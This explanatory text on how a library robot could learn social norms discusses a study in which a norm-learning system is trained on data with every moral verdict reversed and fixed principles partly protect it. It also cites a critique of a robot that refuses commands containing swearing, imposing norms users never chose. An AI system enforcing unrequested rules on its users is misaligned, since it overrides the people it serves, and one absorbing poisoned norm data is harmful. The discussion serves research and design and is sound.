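The most serious problem is that communities can hold harmful norms. White Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history. A careful survey at the time would have recorded that support, and better sampling would only have measured it more precisely. Olson and Forbus, whose system learns norms from plain sentences, concede that any such method could pick up outdated gender standards, and argue that moral norms need more than empirical grounds.

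*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023) tests whether fixed principles can protect a system from bad training data. The researchers gave the system five principles (four prohibitions, such as "don't harm anyone", and a duty to help) and then trained it on data in which every verdict was reversed, so that hitting people was obligatory. Without the principles, it judged all 34 moral cases wrongly. With them, it judged 28 correctly and still learned 74 of 75 harmless conventions, such as eating with one's fingers. It was right on all 27 cases that rested on a prohibition; a ban on harm, for example, covers every kind of harm. It was right on only one of the seven that rested on the duty to help, which doesn't specify what help is due.

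So fixed principles are a partial answer, and somebody has to choose them. The system also needs information about what counts as harm or unfairness. For example, it could reject a norm of watching shabbily dressed visitors more closely only if it had information that this is unfair. People can check a norm set of a few dozen entries themselves by working out who each norm disadvantages and then asking those people about it.

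Coggins and Steinert also warn that the people consulted may assume that everyone shares their customs. In their example, a receptionist robot asks visitors to remove face coverings, and some Muslim women could reasonably object. A majority can likewise impose its view on a minority. Recruiting people from different groups and checking whether each group supports a norm helps, but only for groups the researcher thinks to distinguish.

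They also object to paternalism, as when a robot refuses commands that contain swearing and so makes its users observe a norm they never chose. The best reply is to have the machine follow norms itself and leave most enforcement to people. A robot that speaks quietly imposes much less on visitors than one that tells them to be quiet.

Norms also change, sometimes without warning. Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 arrived. A robot that learns by observation can react too slowly to such a change, or it can mistake a few rule-breakers for the start of a new norm. The first people to wear headphones in a library might have looked like either one. Asking people what they expect of each other helps to distinguish rule-breaking from a new norm, since a violation that nobody minds any longer is evidence of change.

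Robots can cause some of the change themselves. A robot that keeps following a norm people privately dislike makes the norm look more popular than it is. It can also distort the next survey, because visitors may report a rule they learned from the robot. To check for this, the researcher can ask respondents how they know about a norm and compare the library with a branch that has no robot.

Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to abandon such robots. They recommend involving users, including marginalized groups, in the design and discussing openly whether people endorse a norm or merely go along with it.

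### When to ask again

Some norms barely change in twenty years and others change within weeks, so the library needs to check its norms routinely and keep a list of events that prompt an extra check.

A reasonable routine is to have 40 new visitors judge the whole norm set once a year and to collect new free lists about every five years. The yearly check can't detect norms that have arisen since the last lists, because respondents judge only the norms they are shown. It also misses small changes, because with 40 people each time, support for a norm has to fall from 0.85 to about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The researcher should therefore compare results over several years, not just with the year before.

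She should ask about the affected norms sooner after a new policy, a renovation, a health emergency or the spread of a new device, or when visitors begin to correct the robot about the same thing. The robot's arrival can also change norms. A survey shortly before it starts work gives her a baseline, and another about three months later can show whether visitors have begun to expect different things of each other or of the robot.
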